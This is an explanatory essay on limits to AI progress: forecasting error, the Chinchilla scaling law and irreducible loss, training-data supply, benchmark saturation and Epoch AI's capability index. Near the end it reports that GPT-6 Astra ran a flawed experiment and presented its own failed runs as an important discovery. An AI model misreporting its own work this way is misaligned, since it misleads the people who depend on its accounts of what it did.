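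The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is *p*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second term. For an event with a 70 percent chance, the best possible expected score is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22. Large differences in skill can therefore produce small differences in score, much as draws compress chess ratings.

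But *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. If further research split those 70 percent events into two equal groups, one with a 95 percent chance and the other with a 45 percent chance, the best possible average score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15. An AI system that reads far more than any person might lower its error in this way. Nobody knows the true probability of an election result, so nobody can directly measure how close people are to the limit.

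The best available test compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In the second half of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched them on its benchmark, ForecastBench (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the benchmark compares the latest AI with human forecasts collected once, in 2024, and relies on statistical adjustments to make the comparison. The human sample is also uneven, with 521 resolved questions from datasets but only 57 from prediction markets, according to *The Copier Line*. The two kinds count equally in the overall score.

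AI did less well in a live contest on the site Metaculus. From January to May 2026, 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The professionals still beat the best bots, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. The contest ended before the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, so newer models may have closed the gap.

AI is therefore at or near the level of the best human forecasters. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already close to the limit, AI scores should flatten soon after AI matches them. If people are well short of the limit, AI should pass them and keep improving, as programs did in chess. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing, but parity alone doesn't show that, because it fits both views.

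Another way to test whether forecasts have reached the limit is to combine them. If a weighted average of human and AI forecasts is consistently more accurate than either, neither had reached the limit, because the information for a better forecast was already available. Hurricane forecasting had room to improve by this test, because Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to a weighted average of existing ones made the average substantially more accurate.

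### Acting without better predictions

A task can limit how well any forecaster does, human or machine, just as no checkers player can do better than perfect play. But decisions can still improve after predictions have reached their limit. No poker player can predict the next card better than the odds allow, yet strong players reliably beat weak ones because they bet better under the same uncertainty.

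People also act without long forecasts. Nobody can predict a month ahead where a hurricane will land, but engineers can build sea walls along the whole coast, and officials can prepare evacuation routes and wait for the five-day forecast. People need less advance warning when they can respond faster.

An actor can also change the outcome. A campaign manager who forecasts an election no better than anyone else may still win it by finding more voters. For the same reason, the idea of irreducible error applies less well to persuasion than to forecasting. A persuader tries to change what someone will do, and the limit is how far people can be moved, which chance does not determine. An AI system that forecast only as well as superforecasters could still outperform people at planning for several outcomes at once and at acting within seconds of the news.

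## Language-model training loss and its irreducible part

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI agents, to predict each word in a text from the words before it. A model's errors shrink as it trains on trillions of words, but they can't fall to zero, because the writer could nearly always have chosen a different word. Researchers have estimated the lowest achievable error by training hundreds of models and extrapolating from their errors.

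### How developers score predictions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these predictions are scored. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5 percent after "I", then gives "like" 40 percent and "chocolate" 2 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91. Their average, 2.61, is the cross-entropy loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of 0.

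Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 13.6, which means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13.6 equally likely tokens. Some companies report the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss.

In this stage of training, called pretraining, a computer calculates the loss on one batch of text after another. After each batch, it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. Developers then measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because memorised passages would make the loss misleadingly low.

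### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that a short formula described the final loss. It took the name of Chinchilla, a model they built to test their findings:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data. *E* is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain if *N* and *D* were both infinite.

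Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the second term is 0.357 and the third is 0.356, so the loss is 2.530. With 100 times as many parameters and tokens, the two terms shrink to 0.072 and 0.066, and the loss is 1.955. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so the larger model needs 10,000 times as much computation.

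| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Distance above *E* | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 0.713 | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | 0.314 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.955 | 0.138 | 7.1 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.878 | 0.061 | 6.5 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.844 | 0.027 | 6.3 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 1.817 | 0 | 6.2 |

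The loss falls with each row but never goes below 1.817. Each step multiplies computing power by 100 and removes a little over half of the remaining distance to 1.817, much like the halving sum. If computing power for training grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has since 2010, each step takes just over three years.

A shortage of either parameters or training data raises the lowest loss a model can reach. With only 20 billion tokens, the third term stays at 0.356, so no model of any size can reach a loss below 2.173. The small networks in Jones's Hex experiments levelled off below perfect play for a similar reason.

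These numbers describe the models of 2022, but the main advice from that work has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Most developers now prioritize a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models therefore train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as that advice implies.

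The formula may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) presents a revised version that predicts new training runs better in most cases. On one large set of runs, its error was about two-thirds lower for models bigger than those used to fit it.

### What *E* measures

Suppose half of all writers continue a certain sentence with "tea" and the other half with "coffee". A model that gives each word 50 percent has an average loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A model that gives "tea" 90 percent and "coffee" 10 percent has a lower loss when the word is "tea" but a much higher one when it is "coffee", so its average loss is 1.204. No model can average less than 0.693, because the sentence so far doesn't determine the next word.

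In general, if *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's, the expected loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p ln p is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next token, and D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the extra loss from getting the probabilities wrong. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. *E* is an estimate of the first term, averaged over the kind of text that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

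*E* therefore varies with the text, how the developers split it into tokens, and how much earlier text the model can read. A model that has read the previous three chapters of a novel can rule out continuations that a model that has read only the last paragraph can't. OpenAI's recent models have losses below 1 on computer code, well under 1.82, but only because code is more predictable than most web pages.

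The value of *E*, the irreducible loss, is uncertain even for the same text. Hoffmann's team estimated it at 1.6934 in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate is 0.12 higher, or about four standard errors. They traced the discrepancy to a setting that made the 2022 fitting program stop too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Rounding the constants in the published paper made its predictions even less accurate.

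The two fits show that the early part of such a curve reveals little about its end. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the 2022 constants give a loss of 2.531 and the 2024 constants give 2.530. For the 10-trillion-parameter model, the 2022 constants give 1.744, which is below the irreducible loss implied by the 2024 constants.

Better statistics won't fully remove the uncertainty in extrapolating loss curves. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's computing power, equally good fits gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example where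 both fits were within 1 percent of the best possible, the factor was still about 75.

### Predicting text better than people do

A system whose loss reached *E* would predict text far better than any human, because people are poor at this task. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people did worse on web text than Fairseq-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, both at guessing the most likely next token and at assigning probabilities.

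Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the example in 2023 of a text that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment copies the result from a notebook, while a model has to work out what the experiment found.

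These examples also show that real models may never reach the theoretical floor. The product determines its factors, so they add nothing to the entropy, but finding them may take more computing power than is practical.

Loss therefore has a lower limit, and people's loss at predicting text is far above it. But we can't infer from this what loss a model would need to match people at science or management. Fairseq-125M predicted tokens better than people but could barely write a coherent page, so its lower loss had almost no bearing on superhuman general capability.

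### Losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

AI companies long kept the losses of their leading models secret. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a series of losses going back to 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress and later set limits based on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

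OpenAI measured 13 models on held-out code from its own systems. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) from 40 to 47 percent.

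Loss fell unevenly between those values. It barely changed from GPT-4, released in early 2023, to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). It dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. At METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

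The flat stretch in OpenAI's series was a temporary plateau, though in late 2025 it could easily have been taken as a sign that OpenAI was close to the floor. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. The steep fall that followed would then be OpenAI catching up, and later progress would be slower. This seems at least as likely as a lasting acceleration, given that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that arrived near the bend in the curve as the product of two years' research.

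Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's sample of held-out code is small, and newer models train on more code than older ones, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that models with a low loss on code also tended to have a low loss on web pages and other text, which is some evidence against the second worry. But these were models whose parameters anyone can download, not OpenAI's.

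The loss can't keep falling at the recent rate for long. At 0.156 a year, it would fall from 0.76 to zero in just under five years, and a loss of zero would mean that programmers' next choices were completely predictable.

### GPT-4o and o3

Two OpenAI models show how far capability can rise while loss stays the same. The losses and index scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post. The index combines results from many tests into one number.

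| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than either but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses, scored 130, 133 and 140.

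Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 147.1 on its own index. Scores for models that answer without first reasoning at length rose by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about three years of progress, though OpenAI released them 11 months apart.

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems, often writing out long chains of reasoning, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the approaches that worked more likely. Pretraining loss does not reflect this gain because developers measure it before this stage begins. The loss also measures one prediction at a time, while o3 can try an approach, notice an error and start again.

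Ivanov tried to separate progress due to lower loss from progress due to other causes in 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, newer ones scored 6.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index for each year between their release dates. The best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, would have happened even if loss had not changed. Ivanov warns that the share may differ for the leading companies' models.

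A faster fall in loss also doesn't always bring faster gains in capability. When OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster in 2026, capability indices continued on their earlier trends. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict capability gains from a fall in loss.

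### The supply of text

The third term of the scaling law shrinks only as the training data grow, and people have written a finite amount of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

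A rough calculation gives a similar date, 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that fits both the original Chinchilla model and Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 calculations, more than a thousand times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Developers would reach that level in 2028 if training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2023. They now use more tokens per parameter, so they would reach 300 trillion tokens sooner, and Patel and Han already say the largest models can use hundreds of trillions.

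Patel and Han also tested how much the data had mattered so far. They trained small models that combined data from each year between 2019 and 2025 with model designs from each year, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If this holds for large models, the main source of progress in pretraining depends on a supply of data that is running out. It may not hold, because small models benefit more from careful selection than large ones, which can learn from bigger and messier collections.

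Developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes lower the loss almost as much as fresh text would, after which the benefit fades. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens amount to 1,200 trillion, which supports 16 times as much computing power as one pass does, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. At recent growth rates, developers would then run out of text two years later.

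Model-generated data could allow further improvement. Companies already use models to write textbooks, worked solutions and programs for other models to learn from. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model is trained on the unfiltered output of the previous one, the models gradually lose the rarer features of the original text. Filtering can prevent this where software can check the output. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and running code shows whether it works, so the output that passes contains information the model did not reliably have before.

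Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check, and the supply of practice problems in mathematics and programming is practically unlimited. For the same reason, AlphaZero needed no human games. History, law and management have few such checks, and human writing remains the main source of training data. Patel and Han did not test generated data, but they consider its value a crucial open question.

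According to the 2024 constants, running out of text would only slightly limit how far loss can fall. With 300 trillion tokens, the third term is only 0.011, so a large enough model would be within 1 percent of *E*. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates 600 times beyond the data used to fit the formula, but it suggests that loss may approach its floor at about the same time as the text runs out.

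### Whether scaling is reaching its limits

Stanford's AI100 report, one of a long-running series of reviews of AI, said in November 2026 that scaling is reaching its limits. Many people in the industry had reached the same conclusion two years earlier. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* inferred that neither OpenAI's Orion nor Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, both large new models, was a great advance, based on how the companies had handled them.

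The loss figures published since then partly support that judgement. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, whose loss was only 0.03 below GPT-4's. The scaling law also implies that each further reduction takes many times more compute than the last, and the supply of text is finite. But returns were already diminishing in 2022, when larger models were bringing obvious gains, so diminishing returns now are not a sign that progress is about to stop.

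Capability grew faster during the years when loss hardly changed. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, more than twice the rate for other models. OpenAI changed how it used computing power. GPT-5 probably used less of it in training than GPT-4.5 did, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that using ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning still brought clear gains. In 2026, pretraining also began to improve again.

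The computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold in one step only because it started as a small share of the total. Once it matches the amount used for pretraining, it can grow no faster than total computing power, and limits on electricity and money will eventually slow that growth. It is therefore too early to say that scaling is reaching its limits for capability, although that could become true within several years if no more efficient method appears.

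Even an exact value for *E* would not settle whether AI capability has a ceiling. A small fall in loss can matter a lot for long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result, or hardly at all for tasks that models already do well. When OpenAI published its curve, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

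## Benchmark scores that approach their maximum

A model's pretraining loss is a poor guide to which tasks it can do, so developers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that many models attempt. Most benchmarks are scored out of 100, so scores must eventually level off even if models keep improving at the same pace. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. By late 2026 models had saturated some of the hardest mathematics tests, yet they still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

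### Why a score out of 100 flattens

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest item-response model, a formula for the chance that a person answers a question correctly. Each person has an ability θ, and each question, or item, has a difficulty *b* on the same scale. *Messier* (2026) applies the formula to AI, with a model in place of the person:

P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 2.7. The Elo formula has the same form, with the question as the opponent.

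Suppose a company releases six models, each 2 units more capable than the last. On one benchmark, every question has difficulty 0. On another, half the questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3.

| Ability | Score, equally hard questions | Gain | Score, half easy and half hard | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.7% | | 6.0% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.1 | 25.1% | 19.1 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 22.2 | 44.9% | 19.8 |
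| 1 | 73.1% | 46.2 | 55.1% | 10.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22.2 | 74.9% | 19.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.1 | 94.0% | 19.1 |

The five steps in ability are equal, but scores on the first benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone who saw only the last three scores would think that progress was running out. Scores on the second benchmark rise more slowly in the middle, where the models can answer nearly all the easy questions but very few of the hard ones. Real benchmarks don't follow the logistic curve exactly, but any score that cannot pass 100 has to flatten at the top if improvement goes on long enough.

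Inverting the formula shows that a model with score *s* has an ability ln(s/(1 − s)) units above the difficulty of the questions. Raising the score from 50 to 55 percent takes 0.2 units of ability, while raising it from 94 to 99 percent takes 1.8, about nine times as much.

### Four benchmarks since 2020

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 86.4% in 2023, 90.2% in 2025 |
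| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 78% in September 2024, 92% in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 2% | 40.7% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | 13.4% (o3-mini) | 44.7% by April 2026 |

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and that companies have stopped publishing their results. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, later co-authored Humanity's Last Exam as a harder successor.

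GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65 percent of the full set correctly, and skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly even with access to the web. AI models' scores passed the experts' score in 2024 and kept rising, much as chess programs' ratings did after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

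Raw percentages can be misleading, as they are for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The top score rose from 2 to 40.7 percent in a year, a gain of 3.5 units of ability, and then to 94 percent in about nine months, a gain of 3.1. By this rough measure, which treats all the problems as equally hard, progress was slightly faster in 2026 than in 2025, even though the score was nearing its maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments.

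### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well one year ahead. At the start of 2025, the median forecast in a survey was that the best FrontierMath score would be 40 percent by the end of the year, which was almost exactly right, according to Epoch AI. Respondents expected 60 percent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

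Longer forecasts were far off. The writer Benjamin Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. That 62-point gap amounts to 3.5 units of ability, or roughly one year of progress at the recent pace. A forecast that is off by a year can miss by most of the scale in the steep part of the S-curve, but might miss by only two or three points near the top.

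The S-curve exaggerated Todd's error but did not cause it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had underestimated progress, as Todd had. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The pattern also holds for quantities without a maximum. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

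### Wrong answers in the key

Faulty questions create a second ceiling, below 100. If a fraction *e* of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model gets a fraction *a* of the sound questions right, its score is about

s = (1 − e)a

About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so even a model that knows everything should score no more than about 93.5 percent. A model that gets 96 percent of the error-free questions right scores 89.8 percent, and one that gets 99 percent right scores 92.6 percent. The second model makes a quarter as many mistakes on those questions but scores less than three points higher. A score well above 93.5 percent would suggest that the model saw the answer key in training, since that is the most likely way to match its errors.

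Error rates vary widely among benchmarks. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked thousands of MMLU questions by hand and found errors in 57 percent of those on virology. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated that published research contradicted 29 percent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If that estimate is right, scores in those subjects should level off near 70 percent. A model has scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, so that benchmark must have very few such errors.

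Programming benchmarks can be faulty too. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software, and automatic tests check their fixes. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. An observer could easily have mistaken the resulting plateau in scores for a limit on what models can do.

### How common saturation is

Lennart Justen tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks in 2025. Scores on several had leveled off well below 100 percent, which Justen attributed to saturation and to errors in the questions. On a harder virology test, the best score had more than quadrupled since late 2022, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

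A broader study followed in 2026. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divided it by the random error they would expect in that gap, which gives a ratio *R*. Their saturation index is

S = e^(−R²)

A benchmark's saturation score is close to 1 when the top five models perform too similarly to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a score of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached that level, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

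The figure of "nearly half" is a loose estimate because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the random error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top MMLU score is 92 percent and the fifth is 90. Their method gives an index of 0.75, so MMLU would count as highly saturated. If all 14,000 questions counted, the gap would be nearly six times the random error and the index would be almost zero. When they counted every question on every benchmark, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

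The findings about causes are also tentative. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (55 percent) than among those under two (43 percent). That difference could be due to chance, although age and test size were the two most consistent predictors in a joint analysis. Larger tests were less saturated, which partly follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller random error. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with questions written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate.

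Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models have similarly low scores. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, as it did on some mathematics tests after companies began training models to reason at length. Their index alone can't distinguish the two, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

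Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round saturation by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which is low for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. Except for the slope, this is Rasch's formula with a whole benchmark in place of a question.

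The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose α is 1, and model A scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark while model B scores 90. B is then 2.2 units above A. On a hard benchmark, B scores 20 percent and model C scores 60, so C is 1.8 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A and should get about 98 percent on the easy benchmark.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced those scores. The formula contains no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

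Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. This is the index on which o3 scored well above GPT-4o. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and the scale has no maximum. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the earlier trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores on one benchmark after another flattened, but the index kept rising because researchers kept adding harder benchmarks.

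The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is not strictly true. For example, Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Still, the single number works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. The one-parameter model in *Messier*, which uses results on individual tasks, also ranks AI models in much the same order as the index.

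The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Errors in their answer keys carry over into the index, as does their bias toward subjects that are easy to grade, such as mathematics. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. Estimates are least certain at the top of the scale, because the best models have few unsaturated benchmarks left. By the formula, an error of one percentage point at a score of 95 shifts a model's estimated capability five times as far as the same error at 50. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new version of the index that estimates this uncertainty better.

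### Lewis's argument that capability has no equal units

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. Each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, whereas a point on a test is not a fixed amount of ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50 percent better. The scores rank the two people without measuring how much better one is than the other.

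Lewis objects that the index's equal units come from the formula, not from the data. On the logistic curve, a rise from 27 to 50 percent is one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 percent is two, but a different curve would space the models differently. It is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and the two versions explained almost the same share of the variation, 86.4 and 86.8 percent. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

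Lewis concedes that swapping one reasonable curve for another would barely change the overall picture. The larger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. At about the same time, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which Lewis calculates separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. Some of the apparent acceleration might come from testing reasoning models on reasoning tasks.

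Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the other evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The exception, a set of unusual programming tasks, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. But the method Ho and colleagues used to look for accelerations gave false positives in 38 percent of artificial datasets that contained no acceleration.

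If capability has no equal units, "exponential" and "levelling off" can both describe the same progress. The six imaginary models in this section's first table improve in a straight line when measured by ability. Their score on the first benchmark levels off, while their odds of answering a question correctly grow exponentially, multiplying by 7.4 at every step. Something similar happens with real models. When Epoch AI launched its index, a rise of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, a measure with no maximum, so steady growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

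Lewis's argument undermines many claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. It matters much less to whether AI will surpass people, because that depends only on rank order, which rescaling doesn't change, as in Hutter's chess example. Rescaling also doesn't change the month in which a model first passes a given exam. And if new models no longer beat old ones on any test that still had room for improvement, progress would have stopped on every scale.

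Lewis also accepts that people can sometimes compare distances without a proper unit. The United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although democracy has no natural scale. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and physicists spent a long time refining both instruments and theory before they had a true scale of temperature. AI may get such a theory one day. Lewis thinks that until then, economic measures such as revenue and employment are the least bad summary, because a dollar is at least a unit people care about.

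### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Comparing AI with people requires giving both the same work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of six models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a human colleague. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task, even though the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index. The two are roughly level on the index, but on the staff's tasks Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent.

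In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

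The result is slightly weaker evidence against AI's abilities than it sounds. Two Claude models matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. A set that drops each task once AI can do it will always make AI look incapable. Epoch AI is also a small research organisation, and its own staff did the grading.

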